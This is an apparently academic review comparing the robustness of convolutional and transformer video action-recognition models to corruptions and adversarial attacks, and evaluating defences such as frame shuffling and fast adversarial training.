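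Relative robustness is the share of its clean accuracy that a model keeps. If A is the accuracy on clean videos and A′ the accuracy on damaged ones, it equals

1 − (A − A′)/A = A′/A.

The table gives this share, averaged over all strengths. Only four of the models had public weights for Something-Something v2.

| Model | Noise, Kinetics-400 | Temporal, Kinetics-400 | Noise, Something-Something v2 | Temporal, Something-Something v2 |
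|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3D | 61% | 97% | – | – |
| I3D | 61% | 96% | 40% | 50% |
| SlowFast | 53% | 93% | 22% | 48% |
| X3D | 62% | 94% | 67% | 61% |
| TimeSformer | 84% | 96% | 59% | 78% |
| MViT | 91% | 95% | – | – |

On Kinetics-400, both transformers withstood noise far better than the convolutional models, and they also led under blur, compression and camera motion. Temporal damage hardly affected any model on Kinetics-400, UCF101 or HMDB51. It did affect models on Something-Something v2, where TimeSformer kept the most accuracy. But on that dataset X3D, a convolutional network with only 3.8 million parameters, did better than TimeSformer under noise and compression.

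Resistance to frozen frames is weak evidence of resistance to an attack on one frame. Freezing replaces some frames with copies of others, so the remaining evidence still supports the right label, whereas an adversarial frame adds evidence for a wrong one. SlowFast kept 95% of its accuracy on Kinetics-400 when frames froze. But Hwang and colleagues perturbed one frame at ε = 8 and changed the label of 96% of the clips that a SlowFast model had classified correctly.

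*MATA* (2026), which presents a method for recognising actions from very few examples, also found that missing frames were less harmful than noise. On Diving48, a dataset of competitive dives, dropping frames reduced the method's accuracy from 80.1% to 74.2%, while Gaussian noise reduced it to 63.7%.

### When the damage changes the action

Some temporal perturbations change the action shown in a Something-Something v2 video. If someone pushes a cup from left to right, the reversed video shows it moving from right to left. A model that follows the motion should change its answer, but the benchmark counts the new answer as an error. TimeSformer kept 46% of its accuracy under reversal, while the convolutional models kept 22% to 26%. TimeSformer's higher score could mean it relied less on the direction of motion.

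Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) treat the same behaviour as a strength in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*. They reversed videos from Something-Something v2 and measured how consistently models switched to the opposite action, such as from pushing to pulling. The V-JEPA models scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and 9 times as high as VideoPrism. All of these models are transformers, so attention alone does not determine how much a model relies on frame order.

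Jumbling shuffles the frames within short segments of a video. A model that takes 8 widely spaced frames may receive only one from each segment, in which case jumbling barely changes their order. This could help explain why TimeSformer kept 98% of its accuracy. But Schiappa and colleagues list I3D with 8 frames too, and it kept only 56%, so frame spacing probably isn't the whole explanation. When they shuffled whole segments instead of the frames inside them, I3D kept 77% and TimeSformer 74%.

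Schiappa and colleagues also tested the datasets differently, using ten clips from each Kinetics-400 video but sampling each Something-Something v2 video only once. This may have exaggerated the difference between the datasets.

### The same clip length for every model

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021) removed one of these complications by training every model on 32-frame clips. They applied 12 kinds of damage to videos from half the classes of Kinetics-400 and Something-Something v2. Six are spatial, such as fog, rain and noise, and depend only on a single frame. The other six, including motion blur, compression and packet loss, involve several frames. TimeSformer was the only transformer in their main comparison.

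The table shows the share of clean accuracy that five of the eight models kept.

| Model | Spatial, Kinetics | Temporal, Kinetics | Spatial, Something-Something | Temporal, Something-Something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 75.5% | 88.1% | 75.9% | 81.8% |
| 3D ResNet-50 | 73.9% | 88.3% | 72.1% | 81.4% |
| SlowFast | 69.3% | 87.8% | 69.5% | 79.1% |
| X3D | 68.9% | 86.5% | 76.5% | 80.9% |
| TimeSformer | 83.0% | 90.9% | 79.0% | 85.2% |

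TimeSformer came first in all four columns, but its lead was large only for spatial damage on Kinetics. Bit errors are perhaps the closest of these tests to damage in a few frames, because video compression can spread an error in one frame to the frames after it. They lowered accuracy on Kinetics by 10.7 points for TimeSformer and 11.1 points for I3D, even though Yi and colleagues say a person could not recognise some of the frames.

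On Something-Something v2, much of TimeSformer's overall lead over I3D comes from rain. Averaged across all 12 kinds of damage, TimeSformer kept 82.1% of its accuracy and I3D kept 78.9%. (The paper's summary gives 81.7% for I3D, which does not match the separate scores.) In rain, TimeSformer classified 52.2% of videos correctly and I3D only 30.5%. Across the other 11 kinds of damage, TimeSformer kept 81.8% of its accuracy and I3D kept 81.3%.

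Yi and colleagues also found that robustness rose with model size and computation. TimeSformer has about 121 million parameters, compared with 46 million for the largest convolutional model they tested, so size could account for part of its lead. Schiappa and colleagues disagree about the effect of size. In their tests, MViT was about as robust as TimeSformer with less than a third as many parameters.

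### What pretraining contributes

Attention models are often pretrained differently from convolutional ones, and this alone can change the ranking. Schiappa and colleagues trained some of their models on UCF101 both from scratch and after pretraining on Kinetics-400. From scratch, X3D kept 76% of its accuracy under blur and MViT kept 67%. With pretraining, X3D kept 62% and MViT 79%. Under noise, MViT did better than all four convolutional models with or without pretraining.

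Training on damaged videos changed the ranking too. Schiappa and colleagues collected 4,708 clips of UCF101 actions in unusual settings, including changes in lighting, scenery and style. MViT was more robust on these clips than a convolutional ResNet-50 when both had trained on clean videos, but ResNet-50 did better when both had trained on damaged ones.

Models with the same basic architecture can also differ greatly in robustness. Alrasheed and colleagues compared four transformers of the same size, kept their weights fixed, and trained an identical small classifier on the features of each. When many patches of the Something-Something v2 videos were hidden, V-JEPA 2.1 classified 46.1% of the videos correctly and VideoPrism only 2.7%. V-JEPA 2.1 learned to predict the features of hidden parts of a video, while VideoPrism learned partly by matching videos with text. The models also trained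 on different videos, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pretraining method. Since both models are transformers, a difference between convolution and attention cannot explain the gap.

VideoPrism's features hardly changed in that test, and their cosine similarity to the features of the undamaged videos stayed above 0.98. A small change in the features can remove information the classifier needs, so feature distance is a poor guide to how much damage a perturbation does.

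### Dense and sparse attention

*Brain-Aligned Multi-Stream Video Transformers with Sparse Self-Selection* (Fadaei, Maleki and Dehaqani, 2026) compares two kinds of attention in transformers with two streams, one for detail and one for motion. The dense version uses ordinary attention. In the sparse version, each query receives only the value whose key has the highest score. Both versions have the same number of parameters.

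Fadaei and colleagues randomly altered the test videos, including by changing colour and brightness, rotating, cropping and flipping. With the better method of joining the streams, accuracy on Something-Something v2 fell by 16.3 points for the dense version (from 69.5% to 53.1%) and by 14.7 points for the sparse version (from 73.2% to 58.5%). Both versions lost less than one point on Kinetics-400.

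The sparse version also lost less on Something-Something v2 in three other pairs of models, by 1.1 to 2.6 points. This makes its small advantage on that dataset more credible, although on Kinetics-400 it lost slightly more in three of the four pairs. Some of the drops on Something-Something v2 may not reflect genuine errors, because flipping a video left to right changes the correct answer for actions such as pushing something to the left, and reversal is one of the listed perturbations.

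None of these tests is adversarial, and the robustness comparison includes no convolutional model. Sparse attention could make a model either more or less robust to attack. A small change in the scores has no effect while the same key scores highest, but once another key scores higher, the output switches completely to a different value. I-FGSM could not find such a switch because the choice of key has no useful gradient. An attack would have to replace the hard choice with a smooth approximation, as Fadaei and colleagues do when they train the model.

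### Deliberate attacks

Research on images gives a reason to consider accidental damage separately from deliberate attacks. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) summarises a 2021 study in which Bai and colleagues gave a transformer and a convolutional network of similar size the same training. The two were about equally robust to adversarial attacks, but the transformer performed better on corrupted and unusual images.

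VCR-Bench is the broadest comparison for video. In it, Plinskiy and colleagues attacked a fixed set of 100 randomly chosen Kinetics-400 videos. The main tests use ε = 8/255 and 20 iterations for the white-box attacks, which perturb the whole clip. Each model keeps its own input size and preprocessing. Plinskiy and colleagues call the attacks targeted, but their figures for accuracy under attack are consistent with counting any wrong label as a success.

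The table covers 7 of the 19 models in their published comparison, from the lowest attack success rate to the highest.

| Model | How it combines frames | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | attention and convolution that adapts to each frame | 80.0% | 49.5% | 40.4% |
| TSM | shifts some features to neighbouring frames | 63.1% | 54.9% | 28.5% |
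| TSN | averages scores | 67.8% | 58.4% | 28.2% |
| Video Swin | attention in local windows | 74.8% | 62.0% | 28.4% |
| TimeSformer | divided attention | 75.2% | 66.1% | 25.5% |
| VideoMAE | joint attention | 76.7% | 69.1% | 23.7% |
| R(2+1)D | separate convolutions over space and time | 47.0% | 76.9% | 10.8% |

The best of the 19 models is a transformer and the worst is a convolutional network, but the second and third best are also convolutional. The six models without attention have an average success rate of 64%, and the twelve that rely wholly or partly on attention average 66%. These averages exclude a version of TSM with a few attention blocks. On this evidence, whether a model uses attention does not by itself help predict how easily an attack will fool it.

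The ranking also depends on the measure. Attacks succeed less often on TSM than on Video Swin, but Video Swin is more accurate on clean videos, so the two models classify almost the same share of all videos correctly under attack.

Each success rate averages over attacks of very different strength. Without a defence, I-FGSM succeeded on 93.0% of videos across the models, while an attack that slightly warps the frames succeeded on 9.6%. TSM's average of 54.9% therefore does not show how often I-FGSM succeeds against it.

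### Does temporal aggregation explain the ranking?

Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that robustness depends less on whether a model is convolutional or a transformer than on how it aggregates evidence across frames. The averages for the two families fit the first part of this claim. The second part is harder to support, because models that combine frames in similar ways can have very different attack success rates. TSN and C2D both run an image network on each frame and pool the results, but attacks succeeded on 58.4% of videos for TSN and 69.2% for C2D. TSM, unlike TSN, mixes frames early in the network, yet attacks succeeded slightly less often on TSM than on TSN.

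The suggestion relies heavily on TAdaFormer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Temporally-Adaptive Models for Efficient Video Understanding*, built this model from an image transformer by adding convolutions whose weights change from frame to frame. For frame t, the convolution uses the weights

Wₜ = αₜ · W,

where W is the same for all frames and αₜ depends on frame t, its neighbours and the clip as a whole. Plinskiy and colleagues think that this adaptation makes manipulation less reliable. It could also help an attacker, since changing a frame changes αₜ, and with it how the model processes that frame and its neighbours.

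TAdaFormer's lead seems to extend to the stronger attacks. Plinskiy and colleagues give separate results for seven attacks, two of which rarely succeeded on any model. If the model averages weight all seven equally, the other five succeeded on an average of at most 69% of videos for TAdaFormer, compared with about 90% across all models. The 69% assumes that both weak attacks always failed on TAdaFormer.

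Some of this resistance may come from stopping the attacks too soon, at a limit of 20 iterations. Attacks on TAdaFormer ran for an average of 18.9 iterations, compared with 13.3 on TimeSformer. TAdaFormer also started from a transformer trained on images and text, and the benchmark has no version of it without the adaptive convolutions. Attacks succeeded 72.4% of the time on ActionCLIP, which had similar pretraining, so such pretraining is not enough to make a model robust, but it may still have contributed to TAdaFormer's resistance.

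### Adding attention to TSM

The most closely matched pair in the benchmark is TSM with and without non-local blocks, an early form of self-attention for video. At each position, a non-local block outputs a weighted sum of the features at all positions in every frame. In the versions that MIT HAN Lab released, both models use a ResNet-50 and take 8 frames, and the blocks raise clean accuracy from 74.1% to 75.6%. In VCR-Bench, the blocks raised the average attack success rate from 54.9% to 64.2%.

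With about 63 correctly classified videos for each model, the sampling error is large. For a single attack, the standard error of a success rate p measured on n videos is √(p(1 − p)/n). This gives

√(0.549 × 0.451/63) = 0.063 for TSM, and
√(0.642 × 0.358/63) = 0.060 for TSM with non-local blocks.

The standard error of the difference is √(0.063² + 0.060²) = 0.087, or 8.7 points. The 9.3-point difference is only slightly larger than this, and its 95% interval runs from about −8 to +26 points. A gap this large could easily arise by chance even if the attention blocks had no effect.

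This calculation overstates the error because each rate is an average over several attacks. If the seven attacks succeeded or failed independently on each video, at their average rates across all models, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points. They are unlikely to be independent, since a video that a model barely classifies correctly should be vulnerable to most attacks. The true error is probably between 2 and 9 points, so the published averages are not enough to tell whether the difference is real. The number of videos is also approximate. A clean accuracy of 63.09% is impossible with exactly 100 videos, so the averages must combine runs of different sizes.

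VCR-Bench records the outcome for every video, so the two models could be compared more precisely video by video. This would still compare only two trained networks, and retraining either one might change how often attacks on it succeed. MMAction2's *Action Recognition Models* lists an I3D without non-local blocks and three versions with them. All four use ResNet-50, 32-frame clips and the same pretraining dataset. If attacks succeeded more often on all three versions with the blocks than on the one without, the evidence that attention makes models less robust would be considerably stronger.

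Even a reliable difference would not show that temporal attention caused it, because a non-local block compares patches within a frame as well as across frames. *Non-local Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the blocks, also tested versions that work only across space or only across time. Attacking those versions would show whether either kind of attention makes the model easier to fool.

### Differences in pretraining and input

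Most other pairs in the benchmark differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of attention. Among the models that MMAction2 offers, C2D starts from weights pretrained on images and takes 8 frames of 224 by 224 pixels. The largest MViTv2 for Kinetics-400 was trained from scratch and takes 40 frames of 312 by 312 pixels, almost ten times as many pixels in total. At the same ε, an attacker can change more pixels in the larger input, but each one may matter less to the label, so the net effect is hard to predict.

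The effect of pretraining would be easier to measure, because MMAction2 lists versions of ir-CSN that share a 152-layer design and 32-frame clips but have different pretraining. Some have none, while others were pretrained on sports videos or on 65 million Instagram videos. Their clean accuracy on Kinetics-400 ranges from 76.5% to 82.9%. Attacking these versions under the same protocol would show how much attack success rates can vary among models that combine frames in the same way.

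### Testing one frame on both kinds of model

None of these benchmarks measures how often an attack on one frame succeeds against a transformer. The tests of accidental damage do not exploit a model's gradients, and VCR-Bench reports no attack that selects frames. A model could rank well in either kind of test and still be easy to fool through a single frame, particularly if altering that frame can increase the attention it receives.

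A fair test would use models that take the same number of frames, because one frame makes up more of a shorter clip. The 32-frame models that Yi and colleagues trained, which include TimeSformer, I3D, SlowFast and X3D, would suit this. The experimenter would keep only the videos that all the models classify correctly and run I-FGSM on each frame position in turn, with the same ε and number of iterations. The results should include the average success rate over all positions and the highest rate at any single position, because I3D has a few very vulnerable frames and TimeSformer may have none.

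Two further tests on the same videos would help to interpret the results. Blacking out one frame at a time would show how much each model depends on each frame without any attack. Perturbing all the frames at the same ε would show whether a model resists one-frame attacks in particular or is harder to attack in general.

The test would also need more videos than VCR-Bench uses. If the samples are independent, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 55% and 65% at the 5% significance level requires about 370 correctly classified videos per model. With the 1,900 videos that Hwang and colleagues used in their second study, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 percentage points, small enough to detect a gap like the one between the two versions of TSM.

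## Shuffling frames as a defence

If a perturbation works only at certain positions in a clip, a defender might disable it by moving the frames. In *Temporal Shuffling* (revised 2023), Hwang and colleagues propose randomly shuffling a clip's frames before the model receives them, which requires no retraining. The defence works only if the model can still recognise the action with the frames out of order and the perturbation stops working.

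### What models recognise without motion

Hwang and colleagues took clean versions of the 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that all four of their models classify correctly. They removed all motion by replacing every frame of a clip with copies of a single frame, and tried each frame in turn. SlowFast still labelled 69.4% of these frozen clips correctly, I3D 69.1%, X3D 67.4% and ir-CSN 62.3%, compared with 0.25% for random guessing. The shares would probably be lower for Kinetics-400 as a whole, because the 1,900 videos came from a sample of 4,000 and are likely to be the easy ones.

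Shuffling all the frames of a clip harmed recognition less than repeating one frame, and much less than shuffling the rows of pixels within each frame. The effect depended on the video. The models always recognised a video of someone riding a horse at a breeding farm, whatever the order of the frames. They often failed on a video of someone eating chips, in which the frames show little more than a hand and a wooden wall.

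To test this in a controlled setting, Hwang and colleagues drew eight-frame videos of a simple shape moving across a background. They used eight backgrounds, eight shapes and eight directions of movement to make three datasets, each with eight classes. In Dataset 1, every class has its own background, shape and direction. In Dataset 2, the shape and direction identify the class and the background is random. In Dataset 3, only the direction identifies the class. They trained a small 3D convolutional network on 1,200 videos from each dataset, then shuffled the frames of 400 test videos. The network trained on Dataset 1 remained accurate, and the one trained on Dataset 3 lost the most accuracy. So a network that can identify the class from appearance does not need the frame order.

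Even on Dataset 3, accuracy after a complete shuffle was 28.7%, well above the 12.5% expected from guessing. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to short runs of frames that happen to stay in order. If five frames arrive in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, 5, a kernel three frames long covers (2, 3), (2, 3, 4), (3, 4, 1), (4, 1, 5) and (1, 5), including the shorter groups at the ends, and three of the five groups are still in order. On Kinetics-400, accuracy rose with the share of groups in order, which supports their explanation. The Dataset 3 result may have a simpler explanation. Shuffled frames still show the shape at points along a line, so a network that recognised the line and guessed which way the shape moved along it would be right half the time.

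Transformers have a similar bias towards appearance. *Time Is MattEr* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shuffled the frames of videos from Something-Something v2, where order should matter more than in Kinetics-400. The last column below is the accuracy on shuffled frames divided by the original accuracy.

| Model | Frames | Original order | Shuffled | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer | 8 | 59.1% | 46.4% | 79% |
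| TimeSformer-HR | 16 | 61.8% | 49.7% | 80% |
| TimeSformer-L | 64 | 62.0% | 55.1% | 89% |
| Motionformer | 16 | 66.5% | 43.9% | 66% |
| Motionformer-L | 32 | 68.1% | 40.7% | 60% |

TimeSformer kept most of its accuracy on shuffled frames, and the version with the most frames kept the largest share. Motionformer, whose attention is designed to follow a patch's path through the video, depended more on order. But even Motionformer's features contain less information about frame order in later layers. Yun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict each frame's position from the features at each block, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 99.5% at the third block to 45.6% at the last. Newer video-language models also often fail to account for sequence and motion, according to *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*.

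### Why moving a perturbation can disable it

Adversarial perturbations were much more sensitive to frame order than the videos were. Hwang and colleagues attacked whole clips with I-FGSM at ε = 4/255, after which the models classified at most 8.3% of them correctly. When the frames were then shuffled, accuracy recovered to more than 50% on I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN, however widely they were shuffled. On I3D and SlowFast, accuracy came close to that on shuffled clean clips. X3D recovered less.

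Shuffling may help because it destroys a pattern that the perturbations form across frames, but an attack does not need much of a pattern to work. Hwang and colleagues computed each frame's perturbation with the other frames unchanged, then applied all the perturbations together. This left accuracy between 1.0% on I3D and 11.8% on ir-CSN, only slightly higher than after the ordinary attack. Adding the same perturbation to every frame was less effective, but still reduced accuracy to 17.9% on I3D and 8.3% on X3D.

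The position of each perturbation in the clip seems to matter more. Hwang and colleagues took one frame from an attacked clip and repeated it throughout, so every frame carried a perturbation but nearly all were in the wrong position. I3D classified 61.1% of these clips correctly, compared with 69.1% when the repeated frame was clean. The loss was larger on X3D, where accuracy fell from 67.4% to 45.9%.

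A likely explanation is that I3D's first layer uses a five-frame kernel with separate weights for each frame. There is no particular reason to expect a perturbation computed for the fifth frame's weights to work with the fourth's.

### The algorithm and its two parameters

The defence fills the new clip in blocks of h₂ consecutive frames. For each block, it picks a random starting frame in the original clip, at most h₁ frames from the block's position, and copies h₂ frames from there. It never starts from the block's own position, so no frame stays where it was.

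With h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 2, the algorithm fills positions 1 and 2 by picking a start from frames 2 to 5. If it picks 4, it copies frames 4 and 5. For positions 3 and 4, it can start at any frame from 1 to 7 except 3, and picking 5 gives frames 5 and 6. For positions 5 and 6, picking 2 gives frames 2 and 3. The new clip then begins 4, 5, 5, 6, 2, 3. Frame 5 appears twice and frame 1 may not appear at all, so this is not strictly a shuffle.

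A larger h₂ preserves more of the motion but also more of the perturbation's pattern. Hwang and colleagues chose h₁ and h₂ separately for each model: h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 4 for I3D, 2 and 2 for SlowFast, 16 and 2 for ir-CSN, and 16 and 1 for X3D. SlowFast needs an h₁ below 4 because a perturbation made for one of its vulnerable frames also works four frames away. ir-CSN and X3D need a large h₁ because perturbations made for one frame also work on nearby frames.

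The defence classifies ten shuffled copies of each clip and combines the results, which takes about ten times the computation. A single copy gives most of the benefit. Under the whole-clip attack on I3D, accuracy was 92.2% with one copy and 94.1% with ten.

### Accuracy with and without an adaptive attacker

The table shows accuracy with the shuffling defence. The whole-clip attack is I-FGSM at ε = 4/255, and the one-frame attack uses ε = 8/255. In the last two columns, the attacker knows about the shuffling and accounts for it.

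| Model | No attack | Whole clip | One frame | Whole clip, adaptive | One frame, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7% | 94.1% | 97.7% | 0.6% | 96.9% |
| SlowFast | 95.9% | 89.1% | 95.4% | 2.6% | 85.8% |
| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 70.3% | 86.5% | 6.2% | 82.0% |
| X3D | 90.8% | 37.6% | 48.3% | 1.1% | 16.9% |

Shuffling worked very well on I3D against an attacker who ignored it. Without a defence, I3D had classified only 0.4% of clips correctly under the one-frame attack. On X3D, shuffling raised accuracy under the same attack only from 1.7% to 48.3%. These results may slightly overstate the benefit, since Hwang and colleagues chose the settings using the same whole-clip attack and apparently the same videos.

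The adaptive attacks use expectation over transformation (EOT), a standard way to attack a defence that relies on randomness. The attacker cannot know which order the defence will draw, so at each step they draw K orders of their own and follow the average gradient,

G = (1/K) Σₖ ∇J(Sₖ(X + P), y)

where P is the perturbation and Sₖ is the k-th random shuffle. Shuffling only copies frames, so the attacker can compute this gradient exactly by sending each copy's gradient back to the frame it came from. The resulting perturbation has to work, on average, wherever its frames land.

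Shuffling gave almost no protection against the whole-clip version of this attack. It raised I3D's accuracy from 0.3% with no defence to only 0.6%.

In *VideoPure*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion independently when they compared several defences, including shuffling, at ε = 4/255. On Kinetics-400, a non-local network with shuffling kept 86.0% accuracy under PGD. Its accuracy fell to 6.0% when PGD took the shuffling into account, and to 3.0% when PGD also averaged over 20 random draws at each step. SlowFast's accuracy fell similarly, from 80.0% to 4.0% and 3.0%. Under AutoAttack on UCF101, accuracy with shuffling was 3.3%, or one video out of 30.

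An attacker can defeat shuffling without knowing about it. Jiang and colleagues also ran temporal translation, an attack built to withstand seven-frame shifts, and accuracy with shuffling fell to 4.0% on the non-local network and 5.0% on SlowFast. The settings that Hwang and colleagues recommend for I3D and SlowFast move a frame by at most three positions, well within what the attack is built to withstand. When Jiang and colleagues used temporal translation to transfer attacks from one model to the other, accuracy was 33.3% with shuffling and 32.3% without.

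An attacker can also make the order of the frames irrelevant by adding the same image to every frame. *FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) did this and still fooled C3D and I3D on 62% to 66% of videos after shuffling.

### Where the altered frame goes

The adaptive one-frame attack failed on I3D, although the adaptive whole-clip attack almost always succeeded. The algorithm's settings may explain the difference. The following calculation assumes that the attack altered frame 31, I3D's most vulnerable position in the earlier experiments, and that the model has the padding assumed there.

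With h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 4, the defence fills the 32 positions in eight blocks of four. Frame 31 can enter the new clip only through the last two blocks. The block that starts at position 25 includes it with probability 1/6, at position 28, and the last block includes it with probability 1/3, at position 32. The altered frame is therefore absent from 5/6 × 2/3 ≈ 56% of shuffled clips. Otherwise it lands at position 28, which has a tenth of position 31's weight in I3D's first layer, or at position 32, which that layer never uses. Averaging cannot help an attacker who perturbs this frame, and a larger budget should not help either. When Hwang and colleagues doubled ε to 16/255 in the non-adaptive attack, accuracy stayed at 97.6%.

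An attacker who knew the settings would choose a different frame. By the same arithmetic, frames 28, 29 and 30 each land on a vulnerable position, 27 or 31, in 44% of shuffles. Altering just one of them may still not change the combined result of ten shuffled copies. But one of these three always lands on position 31, I3D's most vulnerable, so an attacker who altered all three would hit that position in every shuffle. Hwang and colleagues do not report a new search for the best frame or an adaptive attack on two or three frames. Without such tests, the 96.9% shows only that shuffling protects I3D against a perturbation of one poorly chosen frame.

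The figure for ir-CSN has a similar weakness. Without a defence, ir-CSN is most vulnerable at frame 1, which the recommended settings leave out of about 71% of shuffles because few blocks can reach back to it. They leave frame 16 out of only about 23%. Since ir-CSN is fairly vulnerable at every position, an attack on a middle frame could well do more damage than the reported one.

X3D's clip has only 16 frames, and its settings let any frame move to any other position. Wherever the altered frame starts, it is missing from 36% of shuffles and appears at least twice in 26%. Hwang and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one X3D frame usually works at others, so moving it offers little protection. This probably explains much of the difference between X3D and I3D.

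### A benchmark in which shuffling did not help

Plinskiy and colleagues tested shuffling and other ways of altering a clip before it is classified, against attacks at ε = 8/255. The table gives the share of all videos still classified correctly under I-FGSM and under an attack originally designed to fool models that rate image quality. Each figure pools the results of many video classifiers.

| Defence | I-FGSM | Image-quality attack |
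|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 9.2% |
| Median over neighbouring frames | 3.8% | 8.7% |
| Shuffling | 5.3% | 24.9% |
| Cropping and resizing | 9.2% | 56.0% |
| Rotation | 14.0% | 58.0% |

Shuffling frames raised accuracy against I-FGSM by only 0.1 percentage points. Rotation was the most effective defence against I-FGSM, but it still left six in seven videos misclassified. Shuffling did help against the image-quality attack, though far less than rotation or cropping.

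The test of shuffling was probably adaptive, meaning that the attacker allowed for the shuffling. Plinskiy and colleagues state that they evaluate a defence adaptively if its gradient can be computed or approximated, and that they mark the others as non-adaptive. Shuffling has an easily computed gradient and is not marked, though they never explicitly say that its test was adaptive. They also do not say whether the attack and the final test used the same frame order. If the order was the same, the attacker faced no randomness and needed only one gradient at each step.

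If the test was adaptive, the 5.3% is in line with the 0.6% to 6.2% that Hwang and colleagues found and the 3% to 6% that Jiang and colleagues found on Kinetics-400. The apparent conflict then comes from comparing the 5.3% with the 94.1% that I3D keeps when the attacker ignores the defence.

If the test was not adaptive, something else must explain the difference. Attack strength is unlikely to explain it, because I3D with shuffling kept 92.0% under a non-adaptive whole-clip attack at the benchmark's budget of 8/255, and Hwang and colleagues ran 30 iterations where the benchmark used 20. The choice of models could matter much more, because X3D kept only 21.1% at the same budget. The benchmark's main comparison covers 19 models but includes none of the four networks that Hwang and colleagues tested, although its software supports all four.

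The number of frames may also contribute. TimeSformer takes only 8 frames, so shuffling can move a perturbation to few other positions, and X3D, which takes 16, did worst of the four networks. But X3D and ir-CSN, which takes 32 frames and came third, also lack the early strides that make position so important in I3D. Four networks are too few to separate the effect of frame count from that of early strides.

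### Models that ignore order

For some of the benchmark's models, there is reason to expect shuffling to fail even against an attacker who has never heard of it. This is an inference, since the published defence results do not separate the models. TSN averages its image network's scores for the separate frames,

F = (1/T) Σₜ s(xₜ + pₜ)

where s gives the scores for one frame xₜ with its perturbation pₜ. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. When the defence moves a frame, the perturbation moves with it, and the image network gives the same scores as before. The version by Hwang and colleagues also repeats some frames and drops others, which changes the average slightly, but if the attacker has altered every frame, every copy is altered too. The same argument applies to C2D, which also pools the features of separate frames.

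Attention by itself does not depend on frame order either. Transformers such as TimeSformer add a learned position embedding to each token, and frame order affects the result only through these embeddings. Yun and colleagues' results suggest that TimeSformer makes limited use of them, so shuffling might weaken a perturbation only slightly more than it weakens the evidence for the correct label. Nobody appears to have tested this on a transformer by itself.

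Shuffling therefore works only if reordering the frames disrupts the perturbation but still lets the model recognise the action. I3D on Kinetics-400 meets both conditions, because its early strides make it sensitive to the position of each pixel change, and the action can still be recognised from the scene. On Something-Something v2, shuffling could lower accuracy considerably even without an attack. A full shuffle reduced Motionformer-L's accuracy from 68.1% to 40.7%, though the milder shuffles used for I3D and SlowFast would disturb the motion less.

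Training models to attend more to time could increase the accuracy they lose when frames are shuffled. Yun and colleagues trained transformers to predict frame order and the direction of movement, and to make low-confidence predictions when the frames were shuffled. Accuracy on Something-Something v2 rose from 62.1% to 63.7% for TimeSformer and from 60.1% to 63.5% for another transformer, X-ViT. But a defence that shuffles every clip is poorly suited to models trained this way, because it would lower their confidence on every input.

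## Adversarial training, purification and certified guarantees

Shuffling leaves the model itself as easy to fool as before. Adversarial training changes the model, while purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the model receives the clip. A certified guarantee is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the predicted label.

### Training on attacked clips

Adversarial training looks for model parameters θ that keep the loss low even after an attack:

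min over θ of (1/N) Σₙ max J(F_θ(Xₙ + δₙ), yₙ), with every entry of δₙ between −ε and ε

The inner maximization runs an attack such as PGD on each training clip, and the outer minimization trains the model as usual on the perturbed clips. A ten-step attack adds ten forward and backward passes to each training step, so training takes about eleven times as much computation. This is practical for small images but much less so for video, where a 32-frame clip has 32 times as many pixels as one frame.

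A single attack step is cheaper but risks catastrophic overfitting to that step. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*, present VFAT-WS, which they call the first fast adversarial training method for video. (The attention-map penalty described earlier also used single-step training, but on precomputed features.)

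VFAT-WS first separates each frame into a blurred version, which holds the low frequencies, and the remaining fine detail. It then moves the detail by N frames and adds it back:

X′ = Shift(X_detail, N) + X_blurred

Each frame keeps its own broad shapes but receives the fine detail of another frame. Adversarial perturbations lie largely in fine detail, so a model that relies less on it should be more robust. A stronger version uses a larger shift and more blur, and mixes in fine detail from other videos. VFAT-WS attacks both versions with one PGD step from a random start.

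The training loss combines the classification loss with two consistency terms:

0.8 (D_weak + 0.8 D_strong) + 0.2 L

L is the classification loss on the weakly altered clip, with and without the attack. D_weak is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's predictions for those two versions. D_strong compares the model's prediction for the attacked, strongly altered clip with its prediction for the unattacked, weakly altered one, so the easier clip guides the prediction for the harder one.

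The table gives the share of all test videos that the models classified correctly. All adversarial training used ε = 8/255, and AutoAttack altered whole clips.

| Dataset and model | Training | Clean | AutoAttack, ε = 10/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101, 3D ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.8% | – |
| | Multi-step adversarial | 42.5% | 30.4% | 24.5% | 102 |
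| | VFAT-WS | 44.5% | 35.7% | 31.3% | 40 |
| UCF101, Video Swin | Ordinary | 59.9% | 3.3% | 2.0% | – |
| | Multi-step adversarial | 40.2% | 27.1% | 22.1% | 372 |
| | VFAT-WS | 61.7% | 46.2% | 37.3% | 115 |
| HMDB51, 3D ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 37.9% | 3.1% | 1.3% | – |
| | Multi-step adversarial | 15.7% | 11.8% | 10.6% | 61 |
| | VFAT-WS | 36.9% | 29.2% | 25.4% | 24 |
| HMDB51, Video Swin | Ordinary | 49.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% | – |
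| | Multi-step adversarial | 18.5% | 11.8% | 11.0% | 220 |
| | VFAT-WS | 48.0% | 35.7% | 31.0% | 69 |

VFAT-WS did better than multi-step training in every case, lost much less clean accuracy, and was about two and a half to three times as fast. The "nearly 490%" speed-up in the paper's summary comes from a comparison with a slower method that adds a restoration network.

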